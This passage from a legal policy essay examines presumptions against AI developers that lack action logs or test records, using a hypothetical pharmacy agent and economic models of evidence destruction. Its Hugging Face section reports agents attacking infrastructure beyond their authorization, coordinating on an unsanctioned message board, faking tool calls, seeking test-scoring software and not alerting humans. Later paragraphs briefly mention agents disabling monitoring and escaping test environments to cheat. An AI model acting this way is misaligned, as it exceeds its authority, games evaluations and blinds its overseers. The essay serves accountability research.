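The French Senate has gone further on copyright, passing a bill that would create a presumption for disputes over whether a developer trained its model on a particular work. The bill would add Article L. 331-4-1 to the country's intellectual property code. Tech Jack Solutions' *France's AI Copyright Law Shifts the Burden of Proof*, which relies on an analysis by the law firm Jones Day, explains that the court would presume use once the rights-holder showed it to be plausible. The provider would then have to disprove it. As of May 2026 the bill was not yet law.

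A novelist might show that a chatbot can recite long passages of her book. The developer could answer with a complete list of its training data that doesn't contain the book, though she might reply that the passages came from reviews or from pirated copies listed under another name. Without such a list, the developer would find it very hard to prove that it never used the book. The bill therefore punishes poor record-keeping quite effectively, even though a missing record isn't what shifts the burden. A company that had deleted a training dataset, as OpenAI did with Books1 and Books2, would have destroyed its best means of rebuttal.

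This works because the disputed fact is a choice the developer made, and a developer can reasonably be expected to know what it trained on. The same low threshold would be harsher on developers in the pharmacy case. It is plausible that the agent changed the dose, but also that the doctor mistyped it, and the developer had no control over the doctor.

An American copyright bill, the TRAIN Act, has a narrower trigger. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists it as introduced and describes a subpoena process for finding out which works a developer used in training. If the developer doesn't comply, the court would presume that it copied the work, though the developer could rebut this. The presumption fits a developer that withholds its training records, but it is less clear how the bill would treat one that truthfully answers that it no longer has any.

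| Proposal | Trigger | Fact presumed or inferred | Developer's answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developer fails to produce required records | Court may infer poor controls, safeguards or testing | Other evidence on the same factor | Model bill, July 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Incident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause | Court may infer that a defect caused the harm | Evidence of another cause | Introduced in Senate, September 2025 |
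| AI Agent Accountability Act | None reported | None reported | Reasonable safeguards | Announced October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | None reported | None reported | Reasonable care is no defence | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| Presumption of AI malfunction | Opaque system makes a consequential decision | System malfunctioned | Explanation of the decision | Academic proposal, 2025 |
| French copyright bill | Use of the work is plausible | Provider used the work | Proof that it did not | Passed by Senate; not law as of May 2026 |
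| TRAIN Act | Developer doesn't comply with a subpoena | Developer copied the work | Proof that it did not | Introduced |

### Strict liability and the log

Some reformers would rather stop requiring claimants to prove the facts they struggle to establish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a second model bill, would make developers of the most capable models strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims wouldn't need to prove carelessness or even a defect. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

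This makes evaluation records less important. A developer that tested thoroughly is as liable as one that didn't test at all, so victims have little need to see the results and the developer can't use them in its defense. Test results could still help prevent the catastrophe, which is a better reason to have them. If several developers contributed to a model, they split the damages according to how much each one contributed to the harm, and records of who changed what would help determine those shares.

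Action logs become more important under this bill, because victims still have to prove that the model caused the harm. A developer can contest several points under negligence law but often only causation under the bill, so it has even more to gain if a log that would prove causation is missing. The bill has no rule for missing logs. Strict liability and a missing-records presumption therefore work better together than as substitutes for each other.

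The bill's threshold works better for a single explosion or blackout than for hundreds of scattered mistakes. The pharmacy patient's injury isn't a catastrophe on its own, but the bill adds up injuries from a developer's models over twelve months. If an agent garbled one order in 1,000 and each garbled order seriously injured someone, it would cause 500 injuries in about 500,000 orders. Nobody could establish that total without logs from hundreds of pharmacies or a very good way of finding the victims.

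### Immunity for publishing documents

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act (*S. 2081*) in June 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would reward developers for publishing documents about their models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this general approach a "carrot", in contrast with the "stick" of liability.

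One proposal would give AI developers immunity from civil liability for errors their products make when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses them to serve a client. To qualify, a developer must publish a model card and a model specification before releasing the product, and keep both up to date. The model card describes training data sources, evaluation methods, performance and limitations. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must give written reasons. It must also warn professionals clearly about known limitations and failures. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

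If a pharmacist counts as a learned professional, the patient would probably lose her claim against the developer whatever the log contained. She might still sue the pharmacy, which has no log. The developer would have a strong reason to produce a good model card but almost no reason to record individual orders.

The bill may even discourage developers from studying their logs. A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a "new and material failure mode". If it misses the deadline and the omission causes harm after that date, it loses the immunity. Searching the logs for wrong doses may reveal a problem and trigger this deadline, so a developer can protect its immunity by deleting the logs unread, unless a claimant can show that it was reckless.

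Congress could instead make the safe harbour conditional on the developer keeping action logs for as long as clients have to sue, and giving them to a client who reports an injury. A developer that deleted the patient's log too early would then lose its immunity. The patient could bring her ordinary claim, but with no presumption in her favour, she would still have to prove it without the log.

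## How would the presumption work in a lawsuit over an AI agent?

The pharmacy case is unusually simple for a dispute about an AI agent. One agent handled one order, and the two numbers that matter are 5 and 50. Other agents work for days and delegate tasks to more agents, so a court may have to follow thousands of actions across several companies' systems to decide who was careless.

### What agents add to the problem of proof

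An agent that takes 2,000 steps may misread a file at step 40 and do everything afterwards correctly. A log that keeps only the last few steps would not show the mistake.

Other companies may also hold parts of the record. If a software firm builds the pharmacy's agent on a rented model, the firm logs the tool calls, the model's owner has the text that went into and out of the model, and the maker of the dispensing system has the order as it arrived. The patient may need all of these as well as the pharmacy's own file, and each company can blame a gap in another company's records.

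In an example of delegation from *Operational Agency*, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. Nobody can sue the agents, the user gave a lawful and general instruction, and the developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses. The article proposes drawing a graph that traces the harm back through the agents to the people and companies behind them. This is a sensible way to organise evidence, but drawing each link requires a record.

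Agents may also do things that nobody told them to do. A developer accused of negligence will then argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. The plaintiff's best answer is evidence that the developer's agents had behaved similarly before, which the developer usually holds.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began during a cybersecurity test of OpenAI's agents. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked it to the test. Hugging Face's forensic team reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs, but OpenAI had the evidence of how many agents took part and why.

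OpenAI let three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spend six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

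The researchers relied on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and the likely author of six more. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent saw the real time.

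The agents' written reasoning was the main evidence of motive. An AI tool labelled the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and could give each agent more than one label. It labelled 97 as seeking access to the software that scored their test, or information about it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully. Some of the reasoning would be very useful to a claimant, such as one agent's remark that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face).

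The findings changed as OpenAI supplied more data. On their first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, the researchers had a nearly complete set and discovered for the first time that agents had successfully faked tool calls. A claimant who receives a developer's own selection of logs could likewise miss important evidence. The analysis also used about $400,000 of AI services, which OpenAI provided free, and few injured people could pay for a similar analysis.

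The researchers don't know why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They noticed faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, all of them obvious small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler fakes. They also couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. For a court, encryption is much better than deletion, since a judge could later order OpenAI to let an expert run the model.

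The terms of the investigation left bigger gaps. Wijk and colleagues agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. A negligence claim would probably depend on those questions. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The researchers stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that they made some drafting decisions out of concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

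One relevant record, the messages from an earlier board that agents were using in June, no longer exists. On 6 July, while fixing a security problem, OpenAI switched to a fresh installation of the system that hosted the board, and it says the switch erased the messages. The next day it approved a restart of the tests, and the attack began on 11 July.

Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence and argued that the erased messages would have shown the danger. Rule 37(e) would probably give Hugging Face no remedy, because OpenAI could hardly have foreseen this claim five days before the attack. A missing-records presumption could help Hugging Face if a law had required OpenAI to keep the messages. But the court should first check whether the June agents' transcripts survive, because they may contain much the same evidence. The court wouldn't need to presume that OpenAI's agents carried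 out the attack, because OpenAI has said they did.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November 2026. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the case is in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He calls this a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers or interferes with the public. He wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from practices he considers risky.

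*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the incident.

The case is only weeks old. Bonta alleges that the extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". This allegation concerns what OpenAI disclosed and doesn't accuse it of destroying evidence. A presumption would become relevant only if the state asked for a record in discovery and OpenAI couldn't produce it.

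According to Boone, the complaint also cites OpenAI's own early October report that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this before causing harm, the record would be missing even though no employee had deleted it or decided not to create it. The court should still count the gap against the developer, because the developer chose what its agents could access. Otherwise, developers would be better off in court if their agents were good at hiding what they did.

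States can also demand evidence before they sue, while the pharmacy patient would normally have to sue first and then ask for the log. Alabama demanded answers from OpenAI by subpoena in August, before bringing any suit of its own over the break-in, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

### Incidents that only the developer can find

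OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, Stanciuc reported. Suppose such a tip named a real person and the police questioned him. He might never learn that an AI system had sent it, and the presumption wouldn't help him if he didn't know whom to sue.

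Developers can't count on their agents to report such events. Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in the Hugging Face transcripts where an agent considered alerting a human, but none did. OpenAI researchers told them that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. If OpenAI had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, as the pharmacy's developer does, the May transcripts would have been gone before the break-in.

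Anthropic has also reported incidents in which agents escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. These logs would help later claimants, because an earlier incident makes it much harder for the developer to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

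### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, already bars one defence in civil cases. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* compares this defence to Air Canada's argument that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument after the chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares. AB 316 doesn't make companies strictly liable. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else for part of it.

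If the pharmacy patient sued in California, the developer couldn't argue that nobody was responsible because the agent changed her dose on its own. It could still argue that the doctor mistyped the dose, that no careful company would have expected the error, or that the pharmacy caused it by editing the system prompt. A log would help settle the claims about the doctor and the pharmacy, and test results would help settle whether a careful company would have expected the error. Baker Botts expects companies to need records that many don't keep now, including monitoring logs and evidence of human oversight.

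AB 316 also covers the pharmacy, even if the pharmacy knows little about how the model works. The pharmacy and the developer may therefore blame each other, and a court could use the log to decide how much each pays. But AB 316 leaves the burden of proof with the patient. If the log is missing and the jurors can't tell whether the agent or the doctor made the mistake, the developer wins without needing the defence that the law bars.

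Monroy argues in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. He advises companies that deploy agents to document how they control the risks.

### Relying on lawsuits

The White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, an approach that works only if developers are legally liable. Treasury Secretary Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. Legal experts doubt that existing law makes developers liable. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts without instructions. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human,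 "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it was unsettled whether AI companies have a legal responsibility to secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

A missing-records presumption wouldn't resolve these doubts, because it can supply a missing fact but not a missing legal duty. The Hugging Face transcripts contain excellent evidence of what the agents were trying to do, but the hacking law is concerned with what people or companies intended. If a court held that OpenAI owed Hugging Face no duty of care, a complete set of logs wouldn't save a negligence claim. The presumption is more useful in cases like the pharmacy's, where the law is fairly clear and the facts are not. (The liability bills in Congress address some of the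 gaps in the law.)

### The pharmacy case, three times

Suppose the patient sues the developer for negligence in a California state court. The developer's pre-release tests showed that the agent garbled 2% of doses, and the developer released it without requiring a pharmacist to confirm changes. The dispensing system's records show an order for 50 mg. A pharmacist testifies that she would have spotted the error if the screen had prompted her to check it.

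The doctor believes he typed 5 mg but admits he was in a hurry, and the pharmacy's edit history has a gap. Suppose also that a new law requires the developer to keep action logs for three years. If the developer has no log, the jury must presume that the agent changed the dose unless the developer proves it didn't.

In the first version, the log survives and shows that the agent read 5 mg and ordered 50 mg. The test results are good evidence of carelessness, the pharmacist's testimony shows that a reasonable precaution would have prevented the injury, and an overdose is an obvious risk of garbled doses. The patient should win. If the log instead shows that the agent read 50 mg, the mistake happened earlier and the developer should win. The presumption doesn't apply in either case.

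In the second version, the developer deleted the log after 30 days. The jurors think the doctor and the agent are equally likely to have made the mistake. Without the presumption, the patient loses, even though she can prove that the developer released an agent it knew to be unreliable. With the presumption, the jury treats the agent as responsible for the change, and she wins.

In the third version, the developer never built a log. The jurors hear the same evidence and are just as undecided, so the patient again loses without the presumption and wins with it, provided the law covers logs that were never made. She may also have a new argument that failing to log was part of the carelessness that injured her. If the agent had garbled other orders, a developer that logged and monitored them might have found the problem before her order. She would have to show that monitoring would have caught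 it in time.

| State of the log | If the agent changed the dose | If the doctor mistyped it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Patient wins with or without the presumption | Developer wins with or without the presumption |
| Deleted after 30 days | Developer wins without it, patient wins with it | Developer wins without it, patient wins with it |
| Never made | Developer wins without it, patient wins with it | Developer wins without it, patient wins with it |

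When the log is missing, the jury can't tell whether the agent or the doctor made the mistake, so the result is the same either way. The presumption makes some developers pay for a doctor's error, but without it some patients injured by an agent get nothing. If the two explanations are equally likely, either rule gives the wrong result half the time. The argument for the presumption is that the developer, unlike the patient, could have prevented the uncertainty by keeping a log.

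Some weak claims would still fail despite the presumption. In the earlier example, there was a 40% chance that the agent had changed the dose and a 60% chance that the doctor or someone at the pharmacy had. An American developer would have to prove only that the agent probably didn't do it, and 60% is enough. A European court that demands a high degree of probability might not accept 60%. The presumption therefore helps an American patient mainly when jurors find the two explanations equally likely, or when there is too little evidence to judge the odds.

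The presumption also wouldn't prove that the developer was careless. If the test results showed no errors in 100,000 realistic orders, the patient could lose in all three versions, because a careful developer might have released the same agent. If the test results were missing too, she would need either a second presumption or an expert to testify that releasing an untested medical agent was careless.

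### When the pharmacy switches logging off

Now suppose the developer sells the agent with logging on, but the pharmacy runs it on its own computers and the pharmacy's manager turns logging off to save storage. It would be unfair to presume anything against the developer, which did what it should and lost its best evidence because of the manager's choice.

The presumption should apply to the pharmacy instead. The log would have shown whether the agent changed the dose and whether a pharmacist approved the order, so the court could presume that the agent made the change and that nobody approved it. Those facts would give the patient a reasonable claim that the pharmacy used the agent carelessly. If the pharmacy then sought a contribution from the developer, it would have to prove its case without the presumption, because the pharmacy caused the gap in the records.

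This allocation could be easy to exploit. A developer might sell every agent with logging off and make customers responsible for records in the contract. Most pharmacies would leave the setting alone, and the developer could then blame them for the missing records. A court should consider who chose the default and whether the customer could realistically have changed it. If a developer sells an agent for handling medicines with logging off, or makes logging so expensive that few customers would buy it, the presumption should run against the developer as well.

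The patient won't know any of this when she sues. *Mackenzie* suggests a duty to explain a missing record from the start, and that duty should cover both companies. Each would state whether it could have kept the log and who turned it off. The presumption would apply to both until one showed that the other was responsible. The software can make this easier by recording every change to the logging setting, including when it was made and from which account. That record takes up almost no space and contains no patient data, so neither company has a good excuse for not keeping it.

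### When the weights are public

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If the pharmacy's IT contractor downloads such a model and builds an agent around it, the developer never sees the prescription or the order, so it couldn't have kept an action log.

A law requiring the developer to build in logging would achieve little, because the software around the weights writes the log, and anyone who runs the model can replace that software. The presumption about the missing log should therefore run against whoever built and operated the agent, probably the contractor, the pharmacy or both.

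Testing is different because only the developer could have tested the model before publishing it. If the developer has no evaluation records, a court might presume that it didn't run the relevant tests, following the German court's reasoning in the lemonade case. But the contractor should also have tested the finished agent, since a model that can copy doses perfectly may still fail if the contractor wrote a bad system prompt.

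Public weights have one advantage for the patient, which is that other people are likely to keep copies, so an expert can probably rerun the model years later. That may be impossible with a model that its developer has withdrawn. The expert can rerun the model only if the contractor recorded which version and settings it used, and kept a copy of any version it modified.

| How the agent runs | Who answers for a missing action log | Who answers for missing test records |
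|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | Developer | Developer |
| On the pharmacy's computers, with logging switched off by the pharmacy | Pharmacy | Developer |
| Built by a software firm on a rented model | Software firm, and the model's owner for any log it had a duty to keep | Model's owner for the model, software firm for the agent |
| Built by a contractor on public weights | Contractor, pharmacy or both | Developer for the model, contractor for the agent |

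In the situation described in the last row, a victim can be left with nobody worth suing. If a hobbyist runs a public model at home and his agent wipes a stranger's files, the presumption runs against the hobbyist, who may have no money or may be impossible to identify. The missing log is no reason to hold the developer liable, since the developer never had the chance to keep one. Someone could still argue that the developer should be liable for releasing a dangerous model, but that is a separate argument for wider liability.

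### How far the presumption should reach

A presumption limited to carelessness would do little for the pharmacy patient. As in *Sweet*, it should extend to causation as well.

But causation has several parts, and a log would help prove only some of them. The patient must show that the agent changed the dose, that a reasonable precaution would have stopped the change from reaching her, and that the overdose caused her injury. A log would have settled the first point, so the court can fairly presume it. The second depends largely on what a pharmacist would have done if the software had asked for a check, which the log couldn't record. The third depends on medical evidence, which the patient can get from her own doctors. She should have to prove the second and third points herself.

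Missing test results should create only a presumption that the developer didn't run the tests, as under the German medical rule. The jury would still have to decide whether skipping them was careless.

The Hugging Face figures suggest how the presumption could work when agents from several companies act together. If the agents on the message board had belonged to a dozen companies, and one company had deleted its transcripts, the board's messages might show that its agents were active but not whether they had attacked Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined it. Presuming that the company's agents had joined would therefore usually be right if they had been there that long. About 58% of all the board's users joined, so a presumption that applied to all of them would be wrong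 far more often.

A court could be 90% sure that an agent joined and still know little about what it did. One agent may have copied a private database while another tried a few commands and stopped. The court could presume that the company's agents took part, but it would need other evidence, perhaps Hugging Face's own logs, to decide how much of the damage they caused.

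## Would the presumption make developers keep better records?

A developer decides when to delete its logs long before it knows who its agent will injure. The presumption can therefore improve record-keeping only if keeping logs looks cheaper than deleting them when the developer makes that choice. A small model, with hypothetical figures and a developer that cares only about money, illustrates when it would.

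### A model of the decision

Suppose a developer spends c dollars a year keeping records. It expects h lawsuits a year, and losing one would cost it L dollars. Its chance of losing a lawsuit is q if it has kept records. Without records, the chance is p under the ordinary burden of proof and r under the presumption.

Keeping records saves a developer money when they reduce its damages by more than they cost. This happens when c is less than hL(r − q) under the presumption, and when c is less than hL(p − q) under the ordinary burden.

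Suppose c is $2 million, L is $500 million, h is 0.02 (one lawsuit every 50 years), p is 0.1 and r is 0.8. A developer that lost every lawsuit would pay an average of $10 million a year. The table gives the expected yearly cost, including the cost of any records, for two developers, one that would lose 40% of its cases if it kept records and one that would lose 90%.

| Chance of losing with records (q) | Keep records | Delete, ordinary burden | Delete, presumption |
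|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $6 million | $1 million | $8 million |
| 90% | $11 million | $1 million | $8 million |

Under the ordinary burden, the 40% developer saves $5 million a year by deleting its records. It saves $2 million in record-keeping costs and avoids paying $3 million in damages because injured people can no longer prove their claims. Under the presumption, keeping the records saves it $4 million a year in damages, which is more than they cost, so it keeps them.

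A developer whose records would make it lose 90% of its cases deletes them under either rule. With these figures, any developer whose records would make it lose more than 60% of its cases does better by deleting them. The presumption therefore does not stop the developers whose records patients need most from deleting them.

Lawyers have understood this calculation for decades. In *Evidence Tampering*, Sanchirico (2004) analysed a manufacturer's decision about whether to destroy its product tests. He quoted a legal handbook that said companies could destroy documents if no request for them was pending or imminent and their contents were "worse than the inference that would be drawn from their destruction".

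But Sanchirico, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, concluded that penalties can be useful even against companies that go on destroying evidence. They work like a tax on unsafe products, because a manufacturer with an unsafe design is more likely to have documents worth destroying. The table shows the same effect. Under the ordinary burden, both developers delete their logs and pay $1 million, so the 90% developer gains nothing by improving its agent. Under the presumption, it could save $2 million a year by making its agent as good as its rival's and keeping its logs. (The model ignores what the improvement would cost, and that a safer agent would probably attract fewer lawsuits.) The presumption might therefore make some agents safer without preserving the logs of those that stay dangerous.

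### A stronger presumption or a fine

Even if a developer without records always lost, so that r was 1, the 90% developer would still delete its records. Deleting them would cost $10 million a year, compared with $11 million for keeping them. The cut-off would rise from 60% to 80%, so some other developers with quite damaging records would start keeping them. An irrebuttable presumption would also face the due process objection that led the court to reject the conclusive version in *Valcin*.

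A separate fine can give developers a stronger reason to keep records than the presumption alone. To make the 90% developer keep them, a court would have to apply the original presumption and also fine it more than $150 million for appearing without records. The fine is so large because the developer expects to be in court only once in 50 years. A regulator that inspected it every year could get the same result with a fine of just over $3 million, or just over $30 million if it inspected one developer in ten each year.

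A fine doesn't help the patient unless she receives the money. That may not matter if the only aim is to influence conduct, since Sanchirico argues that a company responds to the expected penalty for tampering whether or not the penalty corrects a verdict. But the patient would still lose her case because there was no log, so a legislature that adopted the fine should probably keep the presumption too.

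The presumption also does little to deter deletion once a developer has read the log. If an entry would certainly lose it a $500 million case, deleting that entry cuts its chance of losing to 80%, which saves it an expected $100 million. Courts therefore still need the harsher sanctions for deliberate destruction. The law concentrates those sanctions on the period close to a lawsuit, and Sanchirico's explanation is that a company can't easily tell earlier on which documents will matter, so it gains little from targeted destruction. That explains the treatment of paper files well, but it offers little reassurance about AI logs, because a 30-day schedule deletes everything without anyone having to choose.

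### Hiding the gap

In *Detection Avoidance*, Sanchirico (2006) was more pessimistic about shifting the burden of proof. In one of his examples, a Florida court shifted the burden to Morgan Stanley because the bank had stonewalled requests for evidence in a fraud case. The bank kept obstructing, and the court then ordered the jury to essentially take it as given that the bank had aided the fraud.

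He objects that this kind of penalty only makes a company more likely to lose a case it might have lost anyway, and only if the court discovers what the company did. The penalty therefore discourages people from destroying evidence but encourages those who still destroy it to hide the fact.

In the model, if courts applied the presumption in only half of the cases with missing records, a developer without records would lose 45% of the time. Records would then be worth just $500,000 a year to the 40% developer, less than their $2 million cost, so it would go back to deleting them. Courts would have to apply the presumption in more than 71% of such cases to make records worth keeping.

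A strong argument against making the presumption depend on intent, as Rule 37(e) does, is that a developer can hide why it deleted a log far more easily than it can hide that the log is missing. If a missing log were enough to trigger the presumption, the developer would gain nothing by covering up the deletion. It might instead produce a fake log, or one with too little detail to be useful, so the rule would have to specify what a log must contain and require something like a hash chain with fingerprints held by outsiders.

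The rule also needs to be predictable, since a developer that can't tell how judges will treat gaps in its records has little reason to pay for better ones. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, an economic analysis of courts where the parties can distort the evidence, found that the ordinary standard of proof can lead to either efficient or inefficient outcomes, and that telling courts who carries the burden can help bring about an efficient one. This favours a mandatory presumption over the optional inference in the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

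### Who has a reason to disclose?

Good records also have to reach the court. Cen and Alur (2024) considered a similar problem in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which treats audits of AI systems as statistical hypothesis tests. Such a test starts from a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. A company can therefore pass an audit by disclosing nothing if the auditor presumes that its system complies with a requirement, but it has to provide evidence if the auditor presumes that the system doesn't comply.

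Cen and Alur's main example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law doesn't specify which presumption an auditor should use or what period the employer's data must cover. They point out that a presumption of compliance gives employers a reason to release as little data as they can.

Suppose an auditor presumes that the pharmacy's agent garbles at least one dose in 1,000, and will drop this presumption only if an agent that bad would have less than a 5% chance of doing so well in tests. The developer then needs about 3,000 test orders without an error (0.999^3,000 is just under 5%). If the auditor instead presumes that the agent is better than that, the developer can pass without running any tests.

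For the argument to hold, the auditor needs a model of how the data arose, perhaps that the test orders resemble real ones, and has to decide how much risk of a wrong result to accept. The basic version also assumes that the auditor tests one property once. Cen and Alur warn that repeated audits can undermine the guarantees. For example, a developer that could keep testing until it got a clean batch of 3,000 would eventually pass with a bad agent.

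They also acknowledge that such a test may not show whether a system made a mistake on a specific occasion, which is what the patient needs to know. Their argument therefore supports a presumption about missing evaluation records better than one about a missing action log. On their argument, a company also has a reason to disclose only if its results are good, so the developer with the worst agent stays silent under either presumption.

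In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, Hay and Spier (1997) instead asked how to assign the burden of production so that disputes could be settled cheaply. In their model, the court compares the claimant's cost of proving the point, multiplied by the probability that it is true, with the defendant's cost of disproving it, multiplied by the probability that it is false. The side with the lower figure should carry the burden.

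Suppose agents cause 10% of wrong doses. A patient would have to spend $50,000 on discovery and experts to prove that the agent changed her dose, while the developer could retrieve the log entry for $1,000. If patients carry the burden, they need this proof in the 10% of cases where the agent was at fault, which costs an average of $5,000 per case. If developers carry it, they need the log entry in the other 90%, which costs an average of $900. The developer should therefore carry the burden, even though its agent probably didn't cause the error.

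Hay and Spier found that moving the burden of proof wouldn't change how careful defendants are, provided that the legal standard of care is efficient. Their model assumes that the evidence exists and that both sides know what it contains. The party with the burden will present the evidence if it helps, and the court can infer from silence that it doesn't. The defendant then loses if it was careless and wins if it wasn't, whoever carries the burden. This reasoning fails once the log is gone, because the developer may be silent only because it has nothing to present. The model is a good argument for making a developer produce a log it still has, but offers little guidance when the developer has deleted the log.

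They also noted a danger for developers. A defendant that carries the burden may settle a bad claim to avoid the expense of disproving it, and people may sue because they expect this. Hay built a companion model that includes the decision to sue, settlement and uncertainty about the merits.

One argument for leaving the burden with the patient comes from Sanchirico's *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (2008), which found that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, placing the burden on the other party gives the first the strongest incentive to behave well. One possible reason comes from Hay and Spier's model. A careful developer that carries the burden has to pay to prove it was careful, which makes being careful less worthwhile. If the patient carries it, a careful developer pays nothing and a careless one still loses.

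Leaving the burden of proof with the patient works only if she can get the evidence. A missing-records presumption would keep the burden with her as long as the developer keeps its records and hands them over.

### The developer that lost its log by accident

The presumption may also apply to developers that did nothing wrong. Porat and Stein (1997) address this problem in *Liability for Uncertainty*. They define "evidential damage" as the harm a person suffers when someone else makes her case harder to prove, and argue that anyone who carelessly causes it should be liable. In an evenly balanced case, they would shift the burden of persuasion to a defendant that negligently damaged the evidence, but not to one that wasn't at fault.

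They reason that criminal penalties and adverse inferences already discourage deliberate destruction. Claimants have a reason to preserve evidence because they lose when the evidence is evenly balanced. Defendants win those cases, so they have no such reason to preserve evidence that might hurt them.

Porat and Stein reject a broader rule that would place the burden of proof on whichever side has better access to the evidence. A dishonest defendant would still hide a document that would certainly lose it the case, because bearing the burden makes defeat only probable. An honest defendant might start withholding ambiguous documents, fearing that any doubt would count against it. This is a good reason to base the presumption on a developer's breach of a duty to keep records, and not just on the fact that developers usually hold them.

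Under their approach, the plaintiff would still bear the burden of proof against a careful developer that lost its log in a flood. The burden would probably shift to the pharmacy's developer. If a company handles prescriptions and knows that injuries can take months to appear, deleting every log after 30 days looks careless even if no statute forbids it.

Excusing developers that lose logs by accident is fair, but it weakens the incentive to keep them. If half of the developers that deleted their logs could pass the loss off as an accident, the 40% developer would go back to deleting. The developer should therefore have to prove that the loss was accidental. An honest company will sometimes be unable to do so, and in the model, losing a log raises the 40% developer's chance of losing a $500 million case to 80%.

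Porat and Stein also propose a less drastic remedy, which makes the person responsible for the loss of evidence pay for its value. A court would estimate the case's settlement value with and without the evidence, and award the difference. Suppose the patient's claim is worth $1 million, and her chance of winning was 40% with the log and is 10% without it. Ignoring legal costs, she would get $300,000. This remedy is attractive because an innocent developer doesn't have to pay for the whole injury.

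Unfortunately, accurate compensation gives a developer no financial reason to keep a log. If the 40% developer deletes its records, it expects to pay $1 million a year in ordinary damages and another $3 million for the lost evidence. That is exactly the $4 million it would have paid in damages with its records, and it has saved the $2 million cost of keeping them. To change its decision, the law has to take more from it than the patient lost. Porat and Stein don't rely on compensation alone, and think that shifting the burden would often be the better remedy when the culprit is the defendant. (Courts had still not adopted a systematic remedy by the time of Stein (2014), in *Evidential Damage*, which renewed the call for one after a malpractice ruling in Florida.)

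Protecting innocent developers therefore conflicts with getting the others to keep logs. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error*, a comparison of standards of proof, reaches a similar conclusion about courts in general. It finds that the best system resembles the common law if incentives matter most, and the civil law of continental Europe, with its higher standard of proof, if avoiding wrong verdicts matters more. A legislature that worries mainly about innocent developers could limit the presumption to cases where the evidence is evenly balanced, but more logs would disappear.

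### What companies stop writing down

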